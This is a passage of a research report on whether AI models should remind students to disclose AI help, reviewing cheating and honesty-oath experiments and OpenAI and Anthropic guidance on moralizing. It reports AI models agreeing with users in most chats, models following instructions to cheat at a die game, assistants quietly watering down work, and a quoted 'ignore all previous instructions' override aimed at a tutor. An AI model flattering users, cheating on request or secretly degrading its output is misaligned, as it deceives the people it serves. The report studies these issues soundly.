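An earlier laboratory experiment by the same research group, with 303 people, led to a very different conclusion. In *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), the ethics declaration reduced cheating, a neutral declaration had no effect, and a declaration with a threat increased it. The increase came from people who scored high on a test of reactance, the urge to push back when someone restricts your freedom. The researchers redesigned the study after referees raised doubts about its statistical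 power and about participants guessing its purpose. In the later experiments, which deserve more weight because they were larger and preregistered, the threat no longer increased cheating, even among people prone to reactance.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) ran by far the largest test, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They gave 21,506 people in Britain and the United States either one of 21 honesty oaths or no oath. Participants then played an online tax game in which they earned income by sorting numbers and paid tax only on the income they chose to report, according to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine.

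Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Aarhus BSS's *A promise is not just a promise* gives the range for all 21 as 0.5 to 8.5 points and describes the outcome as the likelihood that people reported their taxes correctly. If that is what was measured, the best oath led about 8 or 9 more people in every 100 to report correctly, and the weakest of the ten led about 4 or 5 more. The best oath also nearly halved tax evasion, so the evasion rate without an oath must have been only a little over 17%, either of tax owed or of people.

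*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers experiments in several countries, also reports smaller effects. On average, taking an oath reduced the odds of behaving dishonestly by about a fifth. If 32 of 100 people would otherwise cheat, about 27 would cheat after taking an oath. In one of the experiments, however, the oath increased dishonesty.

These results conflict less than they seem to. With the group sizes in the number game, chance could hide a true reduction of almost 10 points. The game's results are therefore consistent with an effect as large as the one the best oath had on taxes, but not with one as large as the 22 points in the first Chinese quiz. An honesty oath that helps about 5 people in 100 would produce a clear result with 21,506 participants but usually no significant result with a few hundred.

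### Does naming the punishment help?

Reminders may work only when they mention a penalty, which could explain the disagreement. The best way to check is to compare reminders of the rule with reminders of the penalty in the same experiment.

In the first Chinese quiz, the cheating rate was 22.6% among students shown cases of punished cheats and 31.8% among those shown only the policy. The cases mentioned a permanent note on a student's file and the refusal of a degree. But a calculation from the group sizes shows that the true difference could be anywhere from 22 percentage points less cheating with the cases to 4 points more. The cases were also stories about real people, which students may have found easier to picture than a policy, so a plain statement of the penalty might not have the same effect.

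In the number game, the warning about exclusion worked no better than the appeal to ethics. Exclusion was a mild penalty, and the instructions made clear that payment depended only on the reported number, so participants had little reason to expect an immediate loss. Supervisors warned the German exam students of a more serious penalty, yet some still copied.

Ariail and colleagues review other cases where reminders failed. Wu and colleagues gave students a handout before an exam that explained the legal and professional consequences of cheating, but cheating did not decrease. In Guatemala, Kettle and colleagues tried showing taxpayers honesty statements and information about penalties, and neither worked.

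Naming a punishment doesn't raise the chance of being caught, though it may correct the impression of people who had underestimated that chance. Extra supervisors do raise it, and they eliminated copying in the German exam. A sentence about suspension may frighten a student who had never thought about the penalty, but it gives much less reason to worry to one who has copied before without anyone noticing.

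On this evidence, reminding people of the penalty might work somewhat better than reminding them of the rule, but nobody has shown that it reliably does. An AI assistant usually doesn't know the penalty in a user's course or workplace, and inventing one or giving a vague warning would be worse than mentioning that a rule may exist. The Chinese students who read the policy with no mention of punishment still cheated far less than those who read nothing.

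### Wording, timing and measurement

The tax game gives the best evidence that wording matters, because participants played the same game and the researchers changed only the oath. But some of the difference between 0.5 and 8.5 points must be luck. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 980 people. With 21 oaths, the best result is likely to be due a little to luck, and the same oath would probably do slightly worse in a repeat.

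Forty-four expert researchers proposed, evaluated and selected the oaths. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best, although the experts came closer. A reminder is therefore worth testing even when its writer feels sure of the wording.

Differences in timing don't fully explain why some reminders work and others don't. Zhao and colleagues argue that students who learned the rules when they entered university still need a reminder just before an exam. Their reminders appeared at that moment, but so did the German declaration that doubled cheating. In the number game, people signed a promise and then took a 15-minute survey before they had a chance to lie, so they may no longer have had the promise in mind. But *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that varying the timing of an oath made no difference in one experiment.

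A well-known result about when people should sign a form turned out to be unreliable. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed at the top, before filling in the form, than at the bottom. Cagala and colleagues recount that later researchers could not replicate the result, others found evidence that called the data into question, and the journal retracted the paper. A large replication also failed to reproduce an equally influential experiment in which people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments. Much of institutions' confidence in moral reminders may come from these two papers.

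How researchers measure cheating matters more. The unsolvable questions in China detect individual cheats. Comparing neighbours' answers detects copying between pairs but misses a student who uses hidden notes. Exam scores reflect cheating only when it raises them, and a suspicion score may reflect behaviour unrelated to cheating. Researchers who used all four measures in the same exam might reach different conclusions about whether a reminder worked.

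It also matters whether people think anyone can see them lie. Cagala and colleagues describe an online experiment by Schild and colleagues in which people promised that their information was true. The promise reduced the estimated probability of dishonesty by 8 percentage points when the researchers could not observe individual lies, but made no significant difference when they could. Perhaps people who will lie even when someone can see them are too determined for a promise to stop them. In the number game, the computer recorded every draw, and the researchers think participants probably realized this, so those participants may have been particularly hard to influence.

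### What a declaration suggests about other people

Cagala and colleagues instead think the declaration in the German exam weakened the social norm against cheating, and their further experiments support this. A new student may assume that almost nobody copies. When the university then asks everyone to sign a promise not to copy, the student may conclude that copying is common and that being honest would put them at a disadvantage.

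This explanation fits the setting well. The university had no honour code, and the department had not used declarations before, so the request would have stood out. Students had high expectations of each other's honesty, and those expectations could fall a long way. In the number game, people already expected less honesty from each other, and a declaration made no difference.

It might also explain some of the contrast with China, where more than half the students cheated without a reminder. Students at such a university probably know that cheating is common, so they can't learn much about that from a reminder, but they can still learn that the university objects.

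But the cases of punished cheats are a problem for the theory. Students given these cases were told directly that other students had cheated, yet they had the lowest cheating rate in the first experiment. Perhaps the bad example mattered less because the people in it had lost their degrees. That is plausible, but explanations of this kind make a theory hard to disprove.

A trial in San Diego could have helped to settle this. Its registered plan, *Messaging to Support Academic Integrity* (Brovold, 2021), was to send messages to 5,362 students before two major assignments. One message gave survey results on how likely other students thought they were to cheat and how strongly they preferred that their peers didn't. Other messages covered enforcement, the experiences of students who had been reported, and people who had struggled at university but went on to good careers. The control group received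 the university's short definition of cheating.

The trial is unusually relevant because it dealt with assignments as well as the content of the messages. But its registry entry, last updated in March 2021, contains no results. Its outcome measure was the number of formal misconduct reports, which would fall if students cheated less or got better at hiding it.

A typical reminder or oath probably has a small positive effect, perhaps making around 5 more people in 100 act honestly. Small studies often miss an effect of that size. Local conditions can make it much larger, as in China, or reverse it, as in Germany, and an institution can't easily predict which result it will get.

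### From cheating to disclosure

A reminder might be less effective at getting students to disclose AI use than at keeping them from copying in an exam, because disclosure takes extra work. A student can be honest in an exam by not looking at a neighbour's paper, but disclosing AI use means finding out what the rule requires and writing a statement, often after the student has finished the work and wants to move on.

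The students in these exams also knew they should not cheat. The German supervisors announced the rules to everyone, and the Chinese students may have learned them on entering university. The exam results therefore probably underestimate how much a reminder can affect users who have never heard of a disclosure rule.

Students who have a lecturer's permission to use AI have nothing to confess, so honesty should be easier for them than it is in an exam. It may be harder for students without clear permission. A message that discourages people from cheating may not persuade them to admit to something they have already done.

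The tax game is closer to disclosure than any of the exams. Players decided how much of their earnings to report, and only they were supposed to know the true amount. Someone who has written an essay with AI is in much the same position. The success of 10 of the 21 oaths is therefore the most encouraging result here for disclosure reminders. But those players made a promise before they started, whereas a disclosure reminder only provides information. The quiz results suggest that information can be enough, at least when it comes from the university that will mark the work, but they don't show whether it is enough when it comes from a chatbot.

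Players in the tax game also had an exact number to report and a place to enter it, while people who have used AI often have neither. Without a form, even a student who wants to be honest has to decide where to disclose AI use, though King's Business School found that having a form doesn't guarantee honesty.

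## Does a reminder work when the AI itself gives it?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether users disclose a chatbot's help after the chatbot reminds them to. In the closest studies, either people decide how to credit an AI without a reminder from a chatbot, or an AI urges people to be honest about die rolls rather than about AI assistance.

### Crediting an AI without a reminder

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to make postcards from New York and upload them to a blog-style website. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, wrote some of the postcards in full, and the upload page had an empty box for the author's name. People did not feel they owned the AI's text, but they often did not name the AI as an author. In a second study, with 96 people, the researchers offered a list of possible authors, and participants credited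 the AI more often.

Seeing the AI listed as a possible answer may have made the difference. But these were separate studies with different participants, so something else could explain it, and signing a postcard doesn't break a disclosure rule.

To test DAISY, a form that drafts disclosure statements for academic papers, Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academics to write a statement for one of their own papers. Just before writing, the academics read that a statement should name the tool and its version, say what they used it for and where in the paper, and accept responsibility for the content. Even so, their statements contained on average 1.9 of the six elements that the researchers looked for, and only about 16% of the academics said where in the paper they had used AI. With the form, the average rose to 4.4.

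Everyone used the form second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers also asked everyone to disclose, so the study can't show who would have done so unprompted. But these academics had just read the requirements and still left most of them out. A reminder that only mentions a rule will probably produce vague statements even when users do disclose. An assistant that offers to draft the statement might do better.

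### Advice to be honest about a die roll

Two papers tested whether AI advice can make people more honest, using a game in which players roll a die in private and can earn more money by reporting a higher number. The researchers can't tell whether a particular player lied. But a fair die averages 3.5 over many rolls, so if a large group reports an average well above that, some of its members must have lied.

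In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), 1,572 people played a game in pairs. Players earned money only if both reported the same number, and the payment rose from $0.50 each for two ones to $3 each for two sixes. In most pairs, the first player read advice before reporting. The researchers had paid other people to write advice for or against honesty, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce more of each kind.

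A follow-up, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), used a larger model, GPT-J. This time 1,817 people played alone, and their pay depended only on the number they reported. The table gives the average reports of players who did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

| | First experiment (GPT-2, pairs) | Second experiment (GPT-J, alone) |
|---|---|---|
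| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| No advice | 4.22 | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| AI advice to lie | 4.99 | 4.59 |

Advice to lie clearly worked, and advice to be honest made no visible difference in either experiment.

Many liars in the second experiment must have told small lies, such as claiming a four instead of a two. Players without advice reported an average of 3.98. If every liar among them had claimed a six, about 33% of these players would have reported one. Only 20.65% did, compared with the 16.67% expected from honest players.

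The failure of honesty advice is less certain than the matching averages suggest. In the second experiment, players without advice reported 0.48 more than the honest average. When all the groups that read honesty advice are combined, the published margins of error allow for the advice having lowered the average report by up to about 0.24 or raised it by up to about 0.21, compared with no advice. The advice could have removed half of the inflation or made it somewhat worse. The better honesty oaths in the tax game changed what roughly 5 to 8 people in 100 did. If 5 players in 100 switched from always claiming a six to reporting their real roll, the average would fall by only about 0.13, and an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect that.

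The source of the advice does not seem to have been the problem. Honesty advice written by people worked no better than the AI's, and telling players the source made no difference. But the human advisers were anonymous strangers, and neither experiment compared a chatbot with someone who has authority over the person being advised, such as the lecturer who will mark their essay.

The content of the advice is a more likely problem. Most of the 20 GPT-J texts were moral appeals or warnings, such as "Be honest and don't be a liar." One claimed that the computer could see everything, although the players rolled in private. Another told players to be honest but also to try to get as high a number as possible. The players had already passed a test on the rules, so they learned almost nothing true from the advice.

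Their answers to a later survey fit this explanation. Players without advice rated how appropriate it was to inflate a roll at about 25 out of 100. Those who knowingly read honesty advice rated it 26, and those who knowingly read advice to lie rated it 34. The advice to lie seems to have given people an excuse, while the honesty advice repeated what they already thought. Players who read honesty advice also reported feeling less guilty than players without advice, even though they had lied about as much.

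### Newer assistants

GPT-2 and GPT-J were far weaker than the assistants people use now, and a model that writes better might be more convincing. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they had a live chat with the model or another participant, or no chat at all. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

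Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But on average they pledged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. A calculation from the published statistics puts the model's effect between about £10 less and £1 more than with no advice. Users may therefore like an assistant's advice without acting on it.

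The researchers had not told the model to encourage giving, so the study did not test whether urging people to give works. When they asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In live chats where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37. It affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations. A disclosure reminder could weaken in the same way. An assistant might tell a student to check the rules, then agree when the student replies that nobody on the course bothers.

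Other recent results are mixed. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice made people more generous than AI advice did, and a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice.

Advice can affect how others judge a person's behaviour even when it doesn't change that behaviour. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished selfish people who had first read advice to be generous more harshly than those who had read no advice. The punishment was similar whether the advice came from a person or an AI. Likewise, a lecturer who later sees the chat may think worse of a student who ignored a disclosure reminder than of one whose assistant never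 mentioned disclosure.

### Letting a machine do the lying

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask machines to do for them. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them, earning more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. They saw the rolls on a screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling in private.

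Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. When people had to tell the program exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train the program on, about 50% chose the honest set. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

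The researchers think the dial has this effect because it lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. Similarly, a student can submit an AI-written essay and say nothing about the AI, without ever typing a false statement. The student can still do this after reading a disclosure reminder. But people who gave instructions in ordinary language were about as honest as those who wrote exact rules, so chatting with an assistant does not necessarily have the same effect as the dial.

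Köbis and colleagues also tested whether ethical messages addressed to the model, and not written by the user, could stop four language models from following instructions to cheat. General statements about honesty and fairness usually did less than an explicit ban on misreporting in that task, and the ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's instructions. This is useful for people who design AI systems, but it doesn't show that a specific reminder would work better than a general one on a student.

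### Exhortation or information

A pessimist could conclude that disclosure reminders will fail because AI appeals to honesty have failed. A student who leaves out a disclosure statement may resemble a player who rolls a two and reports a five. Both know what honesty requires and both have something to gain, so a reminder from an AI is unlikely to change their minds.

But players in the die game knew the rules, while many students don't know that they may have to disclose AI use. A reminder can tell them, so we can learn very little from the die-roll experiments about how these students would respond. Fang and colleagues found that readers are more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary, and an assistant could tell writers this too.

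Some evidence suggests that a short notice can work when it tells people something new. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people before a chat that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. Another group saw only a label saying they were talking to an AI, which 98% of people who saw no label already knew. However, the first notice was a warning about the chatbot, not a request to do something that might lose people marks.

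The die-roll results are a good reason to expect a reminder to have little effect on people who know the rule and would rather not comply. They are weaker evidence about people who have forgotten the rule, since the Chinese university's quiz reminders seem to have worked on students who had probably heard the policy before.

### An experiment that would decide

A university could settle much of this with its own AI assistant, in courses that allow AI but require students to disclose it. Students there would not have to confess to breaking a ban. The researchers would randomly assign each student who asks for help with an assignment to one of three versions of the assistant, all of which help in full:

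- one that doesn't mention disclosure;
- one that adds a general appeal to honesty, with no mention of a rule;
- one that adds a disclosure reminder.

They would also randomly choose half the students in each group to learn the disclosure rule before the assignment and answer a question about it. If reminders work by telling students a rule they didn't know, the third version should increase disclosure mainly among students who haven't been told the rule. If it increases disclosure equally in both halves, it is probably bringing the rule back to mind. If it increases disclosure in neither, the pessimist is right, at least about reminders like this one. The appeal to honesty would show whether any mention of honesty has the same effect.

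The main outcome should be the share of students who submit AI-written text with an accurate disclosure statement. Researchers could find the AI-written text by comparing each submission with the assistant's records, rather than relying on students to admit using it. They should keep every student in the analysis, including those who delete the AI text after reading the reminder. Otherwise, a reminder that frightened honest students into rewriting their essays could appear to make disclosure less common. Researchers could also use the six elements from the DAISY study to measure how much each statement reveals.

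Researchers would also need to check that students saw the reminder. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 27 participants noticed a sponsorship notice in a chatbot's answers, while 29 neither noticed it nor clicked on it. Asking students whether they remember a reminder isn't enough, because in the persuasion study 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label said they had seen one. Researchers should ask the group that received no reminder the same question, to measure how many falsely remember one.

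If the reminder raised disclosure from 20% to 30% among students who hadn't been told the rule, about 300 students in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 24% would take about 1,700 in each group. Checking whether the effect differs between students who knew the rule and those who didn't would take roughly twice as many again. The university would also have to promise not to use the records to punish anyone. Ideally, it would fully explain the comparison only after students had submitted their work, since those who expect a check may disclose for that reason alone.

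## When do users take a reminder as moralizing?

Every disclosure reminder is something the user didn't ask for. A student who requests an essay on the Peasants' Revolt, for example, hasn't asked about the module's rules. Whether the reminder moralizes depends on what it implies about the student, and two reminders with the same information can imply very different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written relevant guidance.

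### OpenAI's guidance since 2024

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the company's guidance for its models, limits refusals to one sentence and rules out preachy ones. OpenAI wanted the assistant to assume best intentions, avoid judging the user, and inform people without trying to change their minds. It compared the assistant to a high-integrity employee whose manager is the ChatGPT user. The employee can suggest a course correction but respects the manager's decision. A disclosure reminder fits that role well, as long as the assistant gives it only once.

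The draft also asked the assistant to consider benefits and harms to the general public, which would include the lecturer who marks the essay. OpenAI has since become more cautious about this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and that the company does not want models to pursue it autonomously. On this view, the assistant would remind students mainly for their own sake, which favors "check, so you don't get caught out" over "be fair to your lecturer".

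Between these two documents, OpenAI put more weight on the user's freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a version that commits OpenAI to letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI also reported that users had asked for models to clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate, though it didn't report how many. These requests suggest that some people who dislike lectures are happy to hear about a problem with their work.

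OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) has the passage closest to a disclosure reminder. If a conversation may be heading against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should note this briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. Unless it learns otherwise, the assistant should assume that those goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. This is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and users can override it implicitly, through context.

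In the history essay case, the passage gives an assistant more reason to write "you would learn more by writing this yourself" than to mention disclosure. But most students would probably find that remark preachier than a disclosure reminder, because it criticizes their choice to ask for the essay. An assistant that mentions disclosure assumes only that they would rather not break a rule by accident.

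OpenAI also discourages excessive disclaimers and reminders that the assistant is an AI, because they waste time and users may find them condescending. Adding a reminder to disclose AI help under every paragraph the assistant edits would probably be excessive for the same reasons.

Asking users whether they are allowed to use AI works less well. OpenAI tells the assistant, in its instructions on illicit behaviour, never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In one of its examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should calculate the volume without first asking whether the user plans to build a bomb, and may add that explosives are dangerous. "Does your module allow AI?" is a question about permission, not intent, but an assistant that withholds the essay until the user answers is using the question in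 much the same way.

### Which comments OpenAI counts as preachy

The examples in the October 2025 edition are more useful than its general advice because they show pairs of replies to the same request. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the good reply mentions that the industry is heavily regulated and then gives the plan. The bad reply starts with ethical questions for the user to consider. Both replies bring up something the user did not ask about, but anyone starting a tobacco company needs to know about regulation. With the ethical questions, the assistant is asking the user to justify wanting to start one.

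In another pair, a student on a video call wants help with an algebra problem while a television is on in the background. OpenAI rejects a reply that suggests turning off the television, calling this a presumptuous judgment. The suggestion may be good advice, but the student asked about algebra and got a comment on their study habits. "You should be careful about relying on AI" would have the same fault, but "Your module may have a rule about AI" would not, because it is about the module.

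A true comment can also annoy people. In OpenAI's example of a condescending reply, a user says that Massachusetts is their favorite state, and the assistant points out that it is technically a commonwealth. The correction makes no practical difference to the user. A disclosure reminder is easier to justify because a student's marks may depend on following the rule, but much less so if the student only wants to fix a comma.

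The closest example to a disclosure reminder comes from programming. A user asks the assistant to add type labels to code that contains a bug. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels, leave the rest of the code alone, and then mention the possible bug. The user gets what they asked for, plus a fact they may want to act on. They probably don't feel accused of anything, since programmers expect bugs. Students may be more sensitive about AI use, which limits the comparison.

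OpenAI is not entirely consistent about how far the assistant should go. In one example, an angry employee who plans to quit the next day asks for a resignation letter. The assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home, and in the reply OpenAI approves of, it discusses the risk to those savings before drafting the letter. That is far more intrusive than adding a sentence under a finished essay. OpenAI justifies it on the grounds that the user had already named saving for a home as a priority. An assistant that has only a request for a history essay has no comparable information about the student.

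### Coursework and honesty towards other people

The October 2025 edition doesn't directly address whether students should disclose AI use. Homework appears in the television example and in one about a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give only hints. When the student types "ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the full solution, the tutor keeps giving hints. That example is about whose instructions take priority, not what the student may hand in.

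Under OpenAI's honesty rules, the assistant should not, by default, mislead users, developers or third parties, either by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding important information. I don't think this wording rules out helping a student with an essay without a reminder to disclose the help, although someone could argue that doing so misleads the lecturer. Only the student makes a claim to the lecturer, by submitting the essay.

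OpenAI says that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies, the terms that apply to people who use its products. It generally leaves such misuse to those policies, and notes that some violations are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. It also forbids the assistant to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. "You must tell your lecturer" sounds like enforcement, while "your module may require you to say so" leaves the matter to the student and the university.

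The rules support a stronger argument based on honesty towards the user. OpenAI wants the assistant to be forthright about possible side effects of its advice or actions, especially ones that the request doesn't clearly imply. One such side effect is that a student could be failed for deception over an essay the assistant helped with. The student may already know this, but the assistant can't tell.

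All this guidance was written mainly for adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because teenagers have different developmental needs. Many of the pupils who ask for help with school essays are in that age group. Explaining a rule would insult a doctoral student, but a 14-year-old may need the explanation.

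### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar view of lecturing, judging by *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post that adapts it into advice for humans. The post lists behaviour that would bother a reasonable person, including unnecessary assumptions of bad intent, lecturing or moralizing, and excessive warnings that aren't necessary or useful. It changes some of Anthropic's wording, so the exact phrases matter less than the general idea, which still allows useful warnings.

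The same list includes giving someone a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them why. An assistant that disapproved of ghostwritten essays might do this by writing a thin 1,500 words and hoping the student rewrites them. The student would have no lecture to resent, but would be worse off than if the assistant had openly refused, because they wouldn't know to look for help elsewhere.

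Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says some specialized models don't fully fit it. A tutoring product might reasonably comment on a student's habits more than a general assistant should.

### What assistants do in practice

A company's written guidance for its models is weak evidence of how they behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

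In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed its guidance significantly better than its best system from the previous May on a set of difficult prompts, though it thought changes to the guidance might explain some of the gain. A newer set of tests, released in March 2026, uses a small number of examples to cover as many statements in the guidance as possible. This is a sensible way to find broad failures, but a model could score well overall and still lecture students about essays.

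The test of ten models on school requests gives a better idea of what students see. The models rarely refused to help with student misconduct, and most of their risky replies included no warning, so a student is much more likely to get help without comment than to get a lecture. The researchers counted warnings of any kind, so the share that mentioned a disclosure rule could be close to zero.

It is hard to learn from ordinary use whether students resent disclosure reminders. If most students have never seen one, complaints about preachy chatbots are probably about refusals and general disclaimers.

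### Reactance

Reactance, the urge to push back against a restriction, starts when a person believes they are free to do something and someone seems to be taking that freedom away. The person gets annoyed and wants the freedom back. They may do the forbidden thing, do it more than they had planned, or think less of whoever gave the order.

Reactance theory suggests that the four replies should provoke different amounts of reactance. A refusal denies the student the essay, and a permission question makes them explain themselves before getting it. A disclosure reminder comes with the essay and takes nothing away, so it should provoke less reactance than either. Silent help should provoke none. This ranking is a prediction from the theory, and an experiment might not confirm it. A student could easily find a polite refusal less irritating than a moralizing note under a finished essay.

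The evidence that threats backfire is mixed. German researchers linked a threatening declaration to more cheating among people prone to reactance, but they did not find the effect again in larger experiments. A sensible designer would still avoid threats, since they didn't clearly help either, but shouldn't assume that one stern sentence will make honest students cheat.

In the die-roll experiments, players who read preachy text written by AI didn't lie more than players who read nothing. This is some evidence that such text doesn't provoke a strong backlash, though the experiments could have missed a modest one.

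But those experiments measured lying, not annoyance. A student can find a reminder insulting, follow it anyway, and use a different assistant next time. A few of the students Lin and colleagues interviewed said they would switch assistants after a refusal. Presumably fewer would switch over a one-sentence reminder, but a company competing for users may worry about losing even a few.

### Habituation

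People also stop noticing things that keep happening without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. An office worker who hears a test alarm every Tuesday eventually stops looking up. The worker doesn't resent the alarm, but could ignore it if there were a real fire on a Tuesday.

OpenAI raises the concern that if an assistant carrying out tasks such as booking travel asks users to confirm every trivial step, they may get used to confirming everything automatically. Disclosure reminders would have the same problem. Suppose a student asks for writing help in 60 conversations during a term and submits text from four of them. A reminder in every conversation would be irrelevant 56 times. The student could reasonably get into the habit of skipping it, and would probably skip it the other four times too.

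Habituation would come on top of ordinary inattention, which already led many participants in the chatbot advertising study to miss the sponsorship notice.

Repetition can also make a reminder more insulting. The first one may tell the student something new, but by the tenth, the student already knows that the module may have a rule, and the assistant seems to doubt that they will comply. Habituation makes students less likely to notice the reminder, but those who still notice the tenth are the most likely to show reactance and be annoyed by it.

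### Four wordings of one reminder

The table shows four ways to tell the history student about disclosure, all of them placed under the full essay.

| Wording | What it implies about the student |
|---|---|
| "Don't pass this off as your own work. That would be cheating." | They are probably planning to cheat. |
| "Honesty matters, so please do the right thing and tell your lecturer that you used AI." | They might not do the right thing unless someone asks. |
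| "You must declare AI use when you submit this, or you could face disciplinary action." | They will submit the text, and may need a threat to follow the rules. |
| "If you plan to hand this in, your module may require you to say that you used AI. I can help you write the statement." | They may not know the rule, and would want to follow it. |

Almost nothing justifies the accusation. It assumes bad intent without evidence, which both companies advise against, and it is wrong about every student who wanted a sample answer. Students allowed to use AI would have the most reason to resent it.

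The problem with the moral appeal is its vocabulary. The phrase "in good conscience" appears twice in OpenAI's examples of judgmental replies, once to a person who uses fentanyl and once to a request for racist jokes. Words like these make the reply about the assistant's principles and the user's failure to live up to them. They also add no facts, so a student who already values honesty still wouldn't know whether the module has a disclosure rule.

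The third wording at least has some content, but the assistant can't know that it is true. The module may allow AI without a declaration, or ban it altogether, in which case declaring it would not make the essay acceptable. A student who checks and finds that the assistant made up a rule has good reason to ignore the assistant next time. In the exam studies, any extra benefit from naming a punishment came from real penalties announced by people who could impose them.

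The last wording avoids these problems. "If you plan to hand this in" allows for students who don't, and "may require" avoids claiming knowledge the assistant doesn't have. The offer at the end makes the note useful, since even academics who had just read the requirements left most of them out of their statements. "Check whether your module allows AI and whether you need to declare it" would be safer because it also covers modules that ban AI, but it sounds slightly more suspicious.

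The plain policy reminder in the Chinese quiz showed that a neutral sentence can be effective. But that reminder came from the students' own university, and a chatbot doesn't have that authority.

The ranking of the four wordings is a judgment based on the companies' examples and research on cheating, none of which measured how users felt about disclosure reminders. Researchers could easily test it by giving students the same essay with one of the four notes or no note, then asking whether they felt accused and whether they would use the assistant again. If 25% felt accused by one wording and 15% by another, about 250 students per wording would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study should include students who have permission to use AI and report their answers separately, since an overall average could hide their irritation.

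### Can an unrequested reminder avoid moralizing?

Some people will object to a disclosure reminder however it is worded. In their view, an adult who asks for an essay should get only the essay, and anything else is a software company's opinion about how they should behave. They may find a polite reminder worse in one respect, because the company pretends not to judge them while raising disclosure, which implies judgment.

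Users don't necessarily take a reminder as moralizing just because they didn't ask for it. People often accept unrequested facts that help them do what they came to do. A post office clerk who mentions that a parcel to Brazil needs a customs form isn't accusing the customer of anything. OpenAI requires a short disclaimer when the assistant discusses legal, medical or financial matters, whether or not the user asked for one.

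Some students feel guilty about using AI, and they may take a reminder to disclose it as a reproach even when it isn't one. Careful wording can't fully prevent this, but the assistant can at least let people turn the reminder off, and stop reminding a student who has said they know the rule.

The opposite objection is that an assistant fails people if it keeps quiet to avoid annoying them. The Kassel student who used AI to revise his term paper lost his place on the degree programme. Compared with that, a moment's irritation seems trivial, even when the assistant irritates many people to help one.

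Of the 1,000 students from the start of this report, 200 didn't know their module's rule. If half of those 200 plan to submit the essay, and one in five of that half looks up the rule because of the reminder, then 20 students check. If the note takes five seconds to read, all 1,000 students together spend about 83 minutes on it, or roughly four minutes for each student who checks. These figures are invented, but the reminder would still look worthwhile if it were several times less effective. It would look much worse if it annoyed 100 of the 1,000 enough to switch to an assistant that never mentions disclosure, because those students would then get no reminder.

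Relevance alone can't justify a reminder, however. The late penalty, the word limit, the referencing style and the risk of losing the file could all affect the student's mark too, and an assistant that mentioned everything relevant would be tiresome. The assistant has more reason to mention the disclosure rule because, unlike the others, it applies only because the assistant wrote the essay.

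## What does disclosure cost the person who discloses?

A student who follows a reminder to disclose AI use may end up worse off than one who ignores it. People who say they used AI often lose trust, esteem or marks as a result, while those who stay silent avoid these losses unless someone else finds out.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), they report that in every experiment people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. Those disclosing included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and designers. According to their EGADE Business School article *I Use AI at Work*, the tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing graphics.

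Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the size of the loss in three cases.

| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

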